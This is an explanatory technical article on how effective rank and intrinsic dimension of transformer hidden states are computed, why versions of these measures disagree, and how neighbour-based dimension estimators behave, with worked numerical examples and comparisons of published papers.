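# Effective Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Transformer Representations, and What a Single Dominant Direction Implies

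## What is a hidden representation, and what would it mean for it to use few dimensions?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. As it processes a text, it keeps a list of numbers for each piece of the text, updates these lists in a series of steps called layers, and uses the last list to predict what comes next. Each list is called a hidden representation, or hidden state. A list has hundreds or thousands of entries, so it is a point in a space with that many dimensions. The points may spread through the whole space or stay within a small part of it. Effective rank and intrinsic dimension are two attempts to quantify this. They measure different properties, and effective rank is close to one for some layers of language models that work well.

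### From text to hidden states

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. A lookup table then gives each token a starting vector. For example, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, vectors of 2,880 coordinates and 36 layers.

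Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block computes, for every token, weighted averages of information from that token and the tokens before it, and it is the only place where anything passes from one position in the text to another. The MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, a small network of its own) works on each token's vector separately. In gpt-oss-120b a router picks four out of 128 such networks for each token, but the arithmetic around them stays the same. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so the hidden state $h_\ell$ of a token after layer $\ell$ is

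$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell ,$$

where $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the outputs of the attention block and the MLP block. The state at any layer therefore equals the starting vector plus everything the blocks have added so far, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of language models, sets out. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A later block can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite, so one very large vector from an early layer can stay in the sum for most of the network's depth. Not every design works this way. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) describes one in which each block takes a learned mixture of all earlier outputs, and measurements on ordinary residual streams need not carry over to it.

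Before each block, the network makes a rescaled copy of the vector. In the common recipe, RMS normalisation, a coordinate $z_j$ of a vector with $d$ coordinates becomes

$$\frac{\gamma_j\, z_j}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_k z_k^2}} ,$$

with a learned factor $\gamma_j$ for each coordinate; the full version in *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) adds a tiny constant under the root. Only the copy enters the block. The stream itself never gets rescaled, a point that *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (2026) makes for the GPT-2 design, and its length tends to grow with depth as the sum gains terms. Measurements on the raw stream and on the normalised copies can therefore disagree badly. If one token's vector is a thousand times longer than its neighbours', it swamps them in the raw numbers, while after normalisation they all have about the same length.

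The last layer's output goes through one more normalisation and then a linear map, which produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

### Which vectors go into the matrix

We can only count the dimensions used by a collection of vectors, not by a single one. Hidden states are usually stacked as the rows of a matrix, with one column per coordinate. The result depends heavily on which hidden states we choose.

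A within-prompt matrix contains the vectors for all the tokens of one prompt at one layer. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) builds one at each layer for each of 7,500 grade-school maths problems and averages the results over problems. An across-prompt matrix has one row per prompt. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal et al., 2025) uses the last token's vector at the last layer for each row, because that vector directly determines the prediction and the last position has access to the whole text. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin et al., 2025) uses both kinds of matrix, but each across-prompt row is the mean of a prompt's token vectors, which can behave quite differently from the last token's vector.

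At the same layer, one of the two matrices can use few dimensions while the other uses many. If all the token states in a prompt lie near one vector, and that vector differs from prompt to prompt, each within-prompt matrix is nearly one-dimensional, but the across-prompt matrix may have hundreds of dimensions. Conversely, if every prompt ends in the word "Answer", the last-token states may closely resemble each other even though the token states within each prompt are as varied as usual.

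Papers also differ in which vectors they measure. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) pools tokens from a whole data sample and measures the output of the attention blocks before it is added to the residual stream. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) separates prompt tokens from early and late response tokens, because further training might make the late reasoning states more alike without changing the prompt's states. The number of rows also matters, because a matrix can't have more independent directions than rows. A 50-token prompt in gpt-oss-120b therefore occupies at most 50 of the 2,880 available dimensions.

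### Singular values, principal components and the mean

Given a matrix $X$, the standard tool is the singular value decomposition. It looks for the direction along which the rows, taken together, reach furthest from the origin: project every row onto a candidate direction, square the results, add them up, and pick the direction with the largest total. It then repeats the search among directions perpendicular to those already found. In symbols,

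$$X = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top} ,$$

where the unit vector $v_i$ is the $i$-th direction, $u_i$ records how far along it each row lies (up to scale), and the singular value $\sigma_i$ gives its strength. The squares $\sigma_i^2$ add up to the sum of all the squared entries in the matrix, so they divide its total squared magnitude among perpendicular directions. The top share is $\sigma_1^2$ divided by that total. If it is close to 1, one direction accounts for nearly everything.

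Principal components are the same directions, computed after subtracting the average row from every row. The squared singular values, divided by the number of rows minus one, are then variances. Subtracting the average can completely change the result.

The four points (10, 1, 1), (10, 1, −1), (10, −1, 1) and (10, −1, −1) lie nearly along a single direction. Their squared coordinates sum to 400 on the first axis and 4 on each of the other two, so the first axis accounts for 400 of the total 408, or about 98%. The singular values are 20, 2 and 2. Centring the points by subtracting their mean, (10, 0, 0), moves them to (0, ±1, ±1), the corners of a square. The first axis then accounts for none of the total, and the other two account for half each.

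| | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncentred | 98.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Centred | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The example is a clean case because the top direction and the mean coincide exactly. Centring then deletes that direction and leaves the others as they were, strengths included, as *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) shows. How often are real data this tidy? Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, examined the folk belief that the top uncentred direction is simply the mean. They proved that the cosine between the two is at least $1-\varepsilon$ in absolute value whenever

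$$\|\bar{x}\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{\bar\sigma_{\max}^2 - \bar\sigma_{\min}^2}{n\,\bigl(1-(1-\varepsilon)^2\bigr)} ,$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the $n$ rows and the $\bar\sigma$ are the largest and smallest singular values after centring. For the four points, a guaranteed cosine of 0.99 requires a squared mean length of about 50, and the actual figure is 100. Kim and You add that the condition gets easier to meet as rows accumulate. That is true only if everything else stays fixed; for rows drawn from one source, the squared singular values in the numerator grow with $n$ too, and what counts is how long the mean is compared with the typical spread around it.

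Subtracting the mean is also different from deleting its direction. If the first coordinates of the four points were 9, 9, 11 and 11 instead of all 10, subtracting the mean would keep the difference between 9 and 11, but deleting the direction would remove it.

Both the uncentred and centred matrices are valid. The uncentred matrix measures how much of the vectors lies in one direction, including the part they share, while the centred matrix measures how the vectors differ from one another. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compute the top share from the uncentred within-prompt matrix, whereas Li and colleagues assume centred features across prompts, so a low number from one paper and a high number from the other do not by themselves show that the papers disagree.

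### Three quantities under one word

So far "dimension" has meant spread along straight directions. Effective rank measures dimension in this sense, using the singular values to count the directions that have a substantial share of the spread. Intrinsic dimension is instead the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the set where the data lie, and that set may be curved.

A set of points can have a lower intrinsic dimension than the number of straight directions needed to capture its variance. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of one, because a single number, the angle, locates any point on it. Yet its points spread equally along two perpendicular axes, so no single straight direction captures more than half of their variance. A helix of radius 1 that makes ten turns while climbing about 2.45 units has nearly equal variance along three perpendicular axes, but the distance along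 the curve is still enough to locate any point. A curve that coils through more perpendicular planes can spread its variance over any number of straight directions while its intrinsic dimension stays at one.

Effective rank can also be lower than intrinsic dimension. In a solid cigar a hundred times longer than it is wide, the long axis holds well over 99.9% of the variance, so the effective rank is practically one, but locating a point inside the cigar takes three coordinates.

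Circles of this kind appear in real hidden states. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) uses prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and finds that, in the language models Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the states for the days of the week and the months of the year form circles in their top two principal components at many layers. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tests whether the space between the weekdays carries meaning, and finds evidence for seven separate states rather than a continuous ring. The variance lies along two directions in either case, but the intrinsic dimension is one for a ring and, strictly speaking, zero for seven isolated points.

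The remaining sense concerns the weights, the learned numbers that define the network, rather than the vectors that pass through it. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way of fine-tuning a model, the change to a large weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, and its rank may be 8 or 16 in a model thousands of coordinates wide. This doesn't limit the hidden states to the same rank, because the change is added to the original weights. The terms are still easy to confuse. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* covers both the covariance of token states and low-rank weight updates. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) uses "rank collapse" for the limit that a matrix in a one-layer transformer approaches during training, but elsewhere the phrase means that the hidden states of all tokens converge as they pass through the layers.

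### The puzzle

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that in the middle layers of Pythia 410M, a small open model, the largest singular value of the within-prompt matrix is nearly as large as the magnitude of the whole matrix. In LLaMA3 8B, the entropy of the squared singular values falls to 0.02 bits, where zero would mean exactly one direction. The models they tested still predict text well. By the last layer, their uncertainty about the next token in ordinary encyclopaedia text is about the same as a choice among 10 to 25 equally likely tokens, out of vocabularies of tens of thousands or more. Simple classifiers trained on the hidden states do best at 25 to 75% of the depth, where the compression is strongest.

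How can a layer be nearly one-dimensional and still carry what the model needs to tell thousands of possible next tokens apart?

The word "nearly" matters because if every state at the last layer were an exact multiple of one vector, the model could produce only two next-token distributions. RMS normalisation would divide out each state's size and keep only its sign. With a second direction, the model could in principle give any token the highest score. If the 201,088 output vectors of gpt-oss-120b were arranged evenly around a circle, a hidden state pointing at any one of them would score that token highest, though the runner-up would trail by only about five parts in ten billion, so the scores would have to be computed very precisely. The number of directions therefore does not by itself cap the number of tokens a model can tell apart. Even the full hidden state has only 2,880 coordinates,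 about one for every 70 tokens.

Weak directions can still be read, as the four points show. The points share the same large first coordinate and differ only in the other two, which together hold 2% of the squared magnitude. After RMS normalisation (with every $\gamma_j$ equal to 1), the second coordinate is only ±0.17. But if the output map multiplies it by 20, a token's score changes by almost 7 between points where its sign differs, which changes the token's odds against one with a constant score about 950-fold.

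Experiments support the idea that a direction's size and its influence on the model's predictions can differ. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) reports that, at almost every layer, disturbances of equal length damage the predictions orders of magnitude more along some directions than along others. Li and colleagues instead removed the strongest directions from the representations. On SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Pythia-1B scored 83.8% with its representations intact, 84.9% without the ten strongest directions, and 22.5% with only those ten. Guessing among four answers would give about 25%. The corresponding scores for the larger OLMo-2-7B were 97.0%, 96.6% and 15.5%.

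That result is striking, but it comes from one fairly easy benchmark, and the ten directions come from a covariance across prompts. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found their dominant middle-layer direction in the uncentred tokens of a single prompt, where one enormous vector is enough to push the top share near 1 whatever the other tokens look like.

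## How is effective rank computed, and why do its versions disagree?

The top share doesn't show how the rest of a matrix's squared magnitude is spread. Effective rank and related measures are meant to summarise the whole spectrum in one number. Del Giudice (2020), in a tutorial on such measures, explains that they convert data spread unevenly over many directions into an equivalent number of perpendicular directions with equal spread. This number needn't be whole, but if the data already spread equally over five directions, it is five. The measures differ in how they define "equivalent" for uneven data.

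### The entropy of a spectrum

The ordinary rank of a matrix is the number of its singular values that are not exactly zero. For measured data this is nearly useless, because rounding errors alone can make every singular value slightly positive. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a smoother count for use in signal processing. They divide each singular value by the sum of them all and take the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

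$$\operatorname{erank}(X) = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Bigr), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

Entropy measures how evenly the shares are distributed. If $k$ directions have equal shares, the entropy is $\ln k$, and its exponential gives an effective rank of $k$. If one direction has the entire share, the entropy is zero and the effective rank is 1. In every other case the effective rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. One of Roy and Vetterli's examples is a correlation matrix for four variables in a ring, with correlation $\rho$ between neighbours and $\rho^2$ between opposite variables. Its ordinary rank is 4 for any $\rho$ strictly between −1 and 1, but its effective rank falls from 4 at $\rho = 0$ to 3.08 at $\rho = 0.5$ and 1.49 at $\rho = 0.9$.

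Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) use this formula in *RankMe* to judge image models trained without labels. They apply it to a matrix with one row per image and change it only by adding a tiny constant to each share.

Li and colleagues also report a quantity called RankMe and cite both earlier papers for it, but they compute the shares from the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the covariance matrix, as $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$. For centred data, these eigenvalues are the squared singular values up to a constant factor. Li and colleagues therefore normalise the squares, while Garrido and colleagues normalise the singular values themselves, and the two versions can give very different results.

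Both versions come from Roy and Vetterli's 2007 formula, which accepts any matrix. It gives Garrido's version when applied to the data matrix and Li's when applied to the covariance matrix, because the singular values of a covariance matrix are its eigenvalues. Roy and Vetterli illustrate the idea with the covariance matrix of two highly correlated variables.

A theorem by Campbell, which Roy and Vetterli use to justify their measure, arguably favours the version based on squared singular values. Suppose we write each of $R$ independent random vectors in terms of its $M$ principal axes, then form every product that takes one coordinate from each vector. There are $M^R$ such products, and we must keep roughly the effective rank to the power $R$ of them for the lost fraction of squared magnitude to vanish as $R$ grows. The shares used to compute this effective rank are shares of variance. Roy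 and Vetterli bring in unsquared singular values by considering vectors whose variances equal those values. Hidden states have variances proportional to the squared singular values, so the theorem supports Li's version, which uses the squares. However, the theorem only concerns how compactly we can describe the variance, and a model may depend on directions with very little variance.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also use squares, dividing each $\sigma_j^2$ by the total squared magnitude, but they leave out the final exponential and call the result matrix-based entropy. An entropy of $b$ bits corresponds to $2^b$ directions, so the 0.02 bits they report for LLaMA3 8B corresponds to about 1.01 directions. However, their plots show "normalized entropy", which usually means entropy divided by its maximum, while the captions give bits. On a 100-token prompt, a value of 0.5 would correspond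 to 10 directions if it is normalised and 1.4 if it is in bits. The ambiguity hardly matters at 0.02, where the corresponding figures are 1.10 and 1.01.

### Giving the strongest directions more weight

The participation ratio starts from the same squared shares $p_i$ but squares them again:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

If we pick two small units of squared magnitude at random, $\sum_i p_i^2$ is the probability that both lie along the same direction. When five directions share the squared magnitude equally, this probability is 1/5, and its reciprocal, the participation ratio, is 5.

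Stable rank, an even simpler measure, divides the total squared magnitude by that of the strongest direction, $\sum_i \sigma_i^2 / \sigma_1^2$, so it is the reciprocal of the top share. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) point out in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* that NE Sum, which divides the sum of the covariance eigenvalues by the largest one, is the same quantity for centred data.

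All the measures based on squared shares belong to one family,

$$N_q = \Bigl(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Bigr)^{1/(1-q)},$$

which gives the exponential of the entropy as $q$ approaches 1, the participation ratio at $q = 2$, and stable rank as $q$ goes to infinity. A larger $q$ gives the largest shares more weight. It follows that effective rank from squares is never below the participation ratio, which is never below stable rank. Effective rank from singular values is never below the version from squares, because squaring widens the gaps between strong and weak directions.

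The power-law exponent $\alpha$ measures how fast the spectrum decays instead. Many spectra roughly follow $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$, which is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$ on log-log axes. A small $\alpha$ means slow decay and many dimensions in use. *α-ReQ*, by Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues, proposed this decay as a test of representation quality, and later papers call the exponent αReQ. *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) reports that the intermediate layers of several types of vision model follow such a law, and that models with $\alpha$ close to 1 tend to do better on other tasks.

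### One spectrum, five answers

Suppose a matrix has 100 directions. One holds 90% of the squared magnitude, and the other 99 share the remaining 10% equally, at about 0.1% each.

| Measure | One direction at 90%, 99 weak ones | Same, top direction removed | Five equal directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank from singular values | 58.7 | 99 | 5 |
| Effective rank from squares | 2.19 | 99 | 5 |
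| Participation ratio | 1.23 | 99 | 5 |
| Stable rank | 1.11 | 99 | 5 |
| Top share | 90% | 1% | 20% |

The top direction's singular value is about 30 times that of any other direction, and its squared singular value is 891 times as large. The 99 weak directions therefore account for 77% of the sum of the singular values and 10% of the sum of their squares. The participation ratio squares each direction's share of the second sum, so the weak directions contribute about 0.01% of the sum in its denominator.

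The last column is included to show that the versions can disagree about which of two layers has more dimensions. Effective rank from singular values gives the spectrum with the dominant direction almost twelve times as many dimensions as the spectrum with five equal directions, while effective rank from squares gives it fewer than half as many. If a model's spectrum changed from the first to the second between two layers, a paper using singular values would report a compression and a paper using squares would report an expansion for the same vectors.

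If a single direction holds the whole 10% instead of the 99 weak ones, stable rank stays at 1.11 and the participation ratio falls only from 1.23 to 1.22. Effective rank computed from squared singular values falls from 2.19 to 1.38, and the version computed from the singular values themselves falls from 58.7 to 1.75. Stable rank and the participation ratio therefore barely distinguish 99 weak directions from one, and a value close to 1 on either is no evidence that the remaining directions are empty.

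Effective rank from squares is only a little better. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use a bound that, for a matrix with top share $p$ and $r$ directions, reads

$$H \le -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)+(1-p)\ln(r-1).$$

The bound is an equality when the weak directions split the remaining share equally, as in the example. With a top share of 90%, the effective rank from squares is at most 3.2 even if $r$ is 4,096. When one direction dominates, all the measures based on squares therefore depend mostly on the top share. The simplest way to learn about the other directions is to remove the dominant one and compute the measure again, which gives 99 in the example.

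Effective rank computed from singular values reflects the weak directions, but also noise. If the 99 directions in the example contained only measurement error, the result would still be 58.7. Arputharaj and colleagues raise a similar concern about RankMe, suggesting that it can reliably detect a collapse but is a poor guide to quality because it also counts directions that don't help tell classes apart. Across 260 vision models, intrinsic dimension was the best predictor of accuracy among the measures they tested, although its reliability also varied with the architecture and training objective.

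The exponent $\alpha$ does worst on this spectrum. Arputharaj and colleagues fit the line from the tenth eigenvalue to the one 90% of the way down. The example is flat over that range, so $\alpha$ is 0, as if there were no dominant direction. A fit to all 100 eigenvalues gives 0.29, and a fit to the first ten gives 2.1. A spectrum of 100 directions that follows a power law with $\alpha = 1$ has a top share of only 19% and an effective rank of 84 from singular values and 40 from their squares. The example has more dimensions than this power-law spectrum according to $\alpha$ over the middle range, but fewer according to every other measure in the table.

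This problem also occurs in practice. Garrido and colleagues found that the power law fitted image embeddings well when they were spread over many directions and badly when they had collapsed. A straight line cannot describe a spectrum with a sharp drop, such as the one that follows a dominant direction.

### The choice and number of rows

Even with the formula fixed, the result depends on how the matrix was assembled. Too few rows lower the result long before it reaches the ceiling that their number sets, because random samples never spread quite as evenly as the population they come from. If hidden states followed a normal distribution with equal variance in all $d$ dimensions, the participation ratio of $N$ of them would be roughly

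$$\frac{Nd}{N+d}.$$

If the states of gpt-oss-120b varied equally in all 2,880 dimensions, a sample of 2,880 states would give an estimate of about 1,440, half the true value, and 25,600 states would give about 2,590. Real spectra are steeper, so the error can be smaller. For image embeddings with 2,048 coordinates, Garrido and colleagues got more than 95% of the final effective rank from 10,000 images, and used 25,600 to be safe. Li and colleagues used 15,000 text sequences and report that their trends hold for other sample sizes and sequence lengths, but this doesn't make their values comparable with values from another sample size.

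Prompt length matters in the same way for a within-prompt matrix. Suppose one direction again holds 90%, but the prompt has only 20 tokens, so at most 19 other directions share the remaining 10%. Going from 100 tokens to 20 lowers the maximum effective rank from 58.7 to 11.2 when it is computed from singular values, and from 2.19 to 1.86 when it is computed from their squares. The participation ratio stays at 1.23. A difference in effective rank between short and long prompts may therefore reflect only their lengths, especially when it is computed from unsquared singular values.

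Longer prompts can also weaken a dominant direction. If all the token vectors are perpendicular and one has 900 times the squared length of each of the others, it holds 90% of the total squared length when there are 100 other tokens, but only half when there are 900.

### Rescaling and centring

Multiplying a whole matrix by a constant changes none of these measures, and neither does rotating it. Rescaling individual rows or columns can change them completely. The 90% spectrum could come from a 100-token prompt in at least two ways:

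- The first token's vector is about 30 times as long as the others, and all 100 vectors are perpendicular.
- All 100 vectors have the same length. Each has a shared component of about 3 units and a component of its own, 1 unit long, and all these components are perpendicular to one another.

The spectra are identical, so no formula applied to them can distinguish the prompts. Rescaling every row to the same length removes the dominant direction from the prompt with the long first token, so every count becomes 100, but changes nothing in the prompt with the shared component. Centring removes the shared component, leaving 99 equal directions, but the top share stays at 90% in the prompt with the long first token.

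RMS normalisation without its learned factors rescales each row. With the factors, it also rescales each column. Some papers instead use a correlation matrix, which gives every coordinate the same variance, so one coordinate with a very large variance can no longer dominate. A paper that says only that it "normalised the hidden states" could mean any of these.

### Averages over prompts

With thousands of within-prompt matrices, a paper has to combine the results somehow. Take two prompts with 100 tokens each. The first has a single non-zero singular value of 1,000, and the second has 100 singular values of 1. Their effective ranks are 1 and 100, with or without squaring. Using unsquared singular values, the combined result could be any of these:

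| What is averaged | Combined effective rank |
|---|---|
| The two effective ranks | 50.5 |
| The two spectra, each first divided by its sum | 19.4 |
| The two entropies, before taking the exponential | 10.0 |
| The two raw spectra | 2.0 |

In the last row, the first prompt dominates only because its numbers are larger. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) use this kind of average in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*. They combine the ordered singular values from 300 prompts and three training runs, then compute one effective rank, which they state is not the mean of the individual effective ranks. They want to compare models whose attention blocks are divided up differently, and they at least apply the same procedure to every model. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues instead average the entropies of the individual prompts.

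Stacking all the tokens from all the prompts into one matrix gives one effective rank for the whole set, instead of an average over prompts. If a thousand prompts each use a single direction, but a different one each time, every average in the table gives 1, while the stacked matrix may have an effective rank of 1,000. For the version based on squares, without centring, Roy and Vetterli's results imply that the effective rank of the stacked matrix can't exceed the sum of the effective ranks of its parts.

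### What a paper needs to report

Four of the papers above made almost entirely different choices:

| Paper | Rows of each matrix | Centred? | Shares from | Combined how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrido and colleagues | One vector per image, 25,600 images | Not stated | Singular values | One matrix |
| Li and colleagues | Last token of each of 15,000 sequences | Yes | Squares | One matrix |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | All tokens of one prompt | No | Squares | Mean entropy over 7,500 prompts |
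| Tokui and colleagues | All tokens of one prompt | Not stated | Singular values | Mean raw spectrum over 300 prompts and three runs |

No two rows of this table allow a direct comparison of values, even though three of the four papers call their measure effective rank.

Readers can compare a reported number with those in other papers only if the paper gives the formula, including whether the singular values are squared and whether the result is an entropy or the exponential of one. The paper also has to give the unit for an entropy and the range of the fit for an $\alpha$. It has to state the layer and token position of the vectors, whether they were taken before or after normalisation, the number of rows and columns, and any centring or rescaling. If there are several matrices, it also has to say at what stage it averaged.

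Better still, a paper can publish the ordered singular values, which are at most a few thousand numbers per matrix. Anyone can use them to compute all of these measures, with or without the strongest direction. Readers can't convert between the centred and uncentred versions using singular values alone, so a paper about a dominant direction should publish both sets.

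## What is intrinsic dimension, and do its estimators measure it?

Intrinsic dimension, unlike effective rank, depends on how points lie relative to their close neighbours. If points are spread evenly along a line, doubling the radius of a ball around one of them doubles the number of points inside. On a plane the number is multiplied by four, and on a $d$-dimensional set by $2^d$. The same holds for a curved set if the ball is small enough that the set is nearly flat inside it.

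The exact definition takes this growth rate to the limit. If $P(x,r)$ is the probability that a randomly drawn point falls within distance $r$ of $x$, the pointwise dimension at $x$ is

$$d(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log P(x,r)}{\log r} .$$

If $P$ is proportional to $r^d$, the quotient tends to $d$. This limit cannot be computed from a finite sample, because below some radius every ball contains only its own centre. Estimators therefore use the distances between neighbouring points, which are the shortest available.

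### Two neighbours are enough

The number of nearby points depends on both their density and the dimension. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco et al., 2017) introduced TwoNN, an estimator in which the density cancels. It needs only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

The ball that reaches the nearest neighbour has volume $\omega_d r_1^d$, where $\omega_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The shell between the first and second neighbours has volume $\omega_d (r_2^d - r_1^d)$. If the points are scattered at random with constant density, these two volumes are independent and follow the same exponential distribution, like the waiting times between random events. A higher density shrinks both volumes by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ratio $R$. The probability that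 $R$ exceeds $t$ is $1/(1+t)$.

Now let $\mu = r_2/r_1$. Dividing the shell's volume by the ball's gives $R = \mu^d - 1$, so the probability of a distance ratio above $\mu$ is $1/(1+\mu^d-1) = \mu^{-d}$. The cumulative distribution is therefore

$$F(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-d}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad -\log\bigl(1-F(\mu)\bigr) = d\,\log\mu .$$

The second form is a straight line through the origin with slope $d$. To estimate $d$, we compute the ratio $\mu$ for every point, sort the values, assign the $i$-th of $N$ the empirical probability $i/N$, and fit the line. Facco and colleagues leave out the largest 10% of the ratios because a few isolated points can distort the fit. On 2,500 points from a 20-dimensional distribution with many far outliers, fitting all the ratios gave an estimate of 6.05, and leaving out the largest 10% gave 22.16. On a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions,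 both fits gave 2.01.

A dominant direction can have very little effect on the TwoNN estimate. Adding the same vector to every hidden state leaves all distances unchanged, so a large shared component can raise the uncentred top share to nearly 1 without changing the estimate. A single very large token vector also has little effect. It lies far from all the other tokens, so it is not a close neighbour of any of them, and in a 100-token prompt it affects only one of the 100 ratios, its own.

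### Using more neighbours

An older estimator uses the distances $T_1, \dots, T_k$ to the first $k$ neighbours. Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, derived it from the same assumption of random points with locally constant density. Given the distance to the $k$-th neighbour, the $k-1$ nearer ones are spread evenly through the ball of that radius. The logarithm of $T_k/T_j$, averaged over them, is then $1/d$ on average, and maximum likelihood gives

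$$\hat d = \frac{k-1}{\sum_{j<k}\bigl(\log T_k-\log T_j\bigr)} .$$

Levina and Bickel average these values over all points and over $k$ from 10 to 20. Under their assumptions, averaging inverses overestimates the dimension by a factor of $(k-1)/(k-2)$. The overestimate is 12.5% at $k=10$ and infinite at $k=2$. In a later comment, MacKay and Ghahramani recommend averaging the logarithms over all points before inverting once. At $k=2$, this gives a maximum-likelihood version of TwoNN.

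GRIDE, short for generalised ratios intrinsic dimension estimator, again uses one ratio per point, but from more distant neighbours, usually the $n_1$-th and the $2n_1$-th. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022), in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, build on a formula for the density of this ratio:

$$f(\mu) = \frac{d\,(\mu^d-1)^{n_1-1}}{B(n_1,n_1)\,\mu^{(2n_1-1)d+1}}, \qquad \mu>1,$$

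where $B$ is the beta function, a normalising constant. A computer then finds the $d$ that best fits the observed ratios. At $n_1=1$ this is TwoNN's distribution. The median ratio is $2^{1/d}$ for every $n_1$, since the larger ball contains twice as many points and so has about twice the volume, but the ratios cluster more tightly around it as $n_1$ grows.

With GRIDE we can vary the neighbourhood size without discarding data, and the estimated dimension may change completely as we do. Denti and colleagues placed 5,000 points along a one-dimensional spiral and added noise in all three coordinates.

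| Estimator | Neighbours compared | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|
| TwoNN | 1st and 2nd | 2.99 |
| GRIDE | 2nd and 4th | 3.01 |
| GRIDE | 100th and 200th | 2.70 |
| GRIDE | 250th and 500th | 1.56 |
| GRIDE | 750th and 1,500th | 1.00 |

Close neighbours differ mostly by noise, which fills all three dimensions, and distant ones differ mostly by their position on the spiral. The final value matches the dimension of the curve that generated the data. But the estimates are still falling steeply at that point, so without knowing about the spiral we would have no reason to stop there. The reported confidence interval, 0.996 to 0.998, is also hard to trust because it treats the 5,000 ratios as independent, even though the neighbourhoods each contain 30% of the data and must overlap heavily.

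Facco and colleagues instead look for a plateau, a range of scales over which the estimate stays constant. They took a flat two-dimensional sheet with slight noise in 20 other directions and computed TwoNN on samples of different sizes. With about 1,000 points, the estimate settled at 2. Larger samples brought the neighbours closer together until the noise raised the estimate above 2, so more data made it a worse measure of the sheet's dimension. Levina and Bickel left an automatic choice of $k$ to later work, which includes *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues, 2026).

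### When the nearest neighbour is far away

In high dimensions, the ratios are all close to 1. Setting $F = 0.5$ gives $d = \log 2/\log\mu$ for the median ratio, as *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) notes. The median is 1.41 for $d=2$ and 1.035 for $d=20$, so small errors matter much more at $d=20$. The table shows how an estimate from the median alone changes if every ratio is 1% too large. The last column gives the distance from the centre within which we would expect to find one point, if 10,000 points are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1.

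| True dimension | Median ratio | Estimate with a 1% error | Distance expected to contain one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.414 | 1.94 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 1.035 | 15.5 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 1.007 | 41 | 0.91 |

If TwoNN's assumptions hold, its maximum-likelihood version has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{N}$ in any dimension, or 1% with 10,000 independent ratios. This follows from a result in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021). The main difficulty is that the assumptions require constant density out to the second neighbour. When 10,000 points uniformly fill a 100-dimensional ball, even the first neighbour of the central point is about nine tenths of the way to the edge. Bringing it within a tenth would take about $10^{100}$ points.

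Most points in such a ball lie near its surface, so a neighbourhood of this size extends well outside the data. The number of points in it grows more slowly than $r^d$, so the estimate is too low. Curvature has a similar effect. Levina and Bickel found the same bias for points on spheres, which have no edge, and thought all dimension estimators shared it. They expected it to matter little in practice, because the interesting data sets would have few dimensions.

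Intrinsic dimension estimators can't safely be assumed to recover the true dimension of neural network representations. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) sampled 5,000 points from balls of known dimension, 20 times for each ball. Both TwoNN and the Levina–Bickel estimator underestimated the dimension by more as it increased, while the number of coordinates in the surrounding space had little effect. In *Intrinsic dimension estimation for locally undersampled data*, Erba, Gherardi and Rotondo (2019) considered every existing estimator unreliable when neighbourhoods contain too few points, and proposed one that uses the data's tangent directions instead.

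To correct the bias, *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) fits two constants for each sample size and uses them to convert average log-log distance ratios into a dimension. Levina and Bickel had objected to calibration in general because the bias also depends on how the data are distributed, which we don't know for hidden states.

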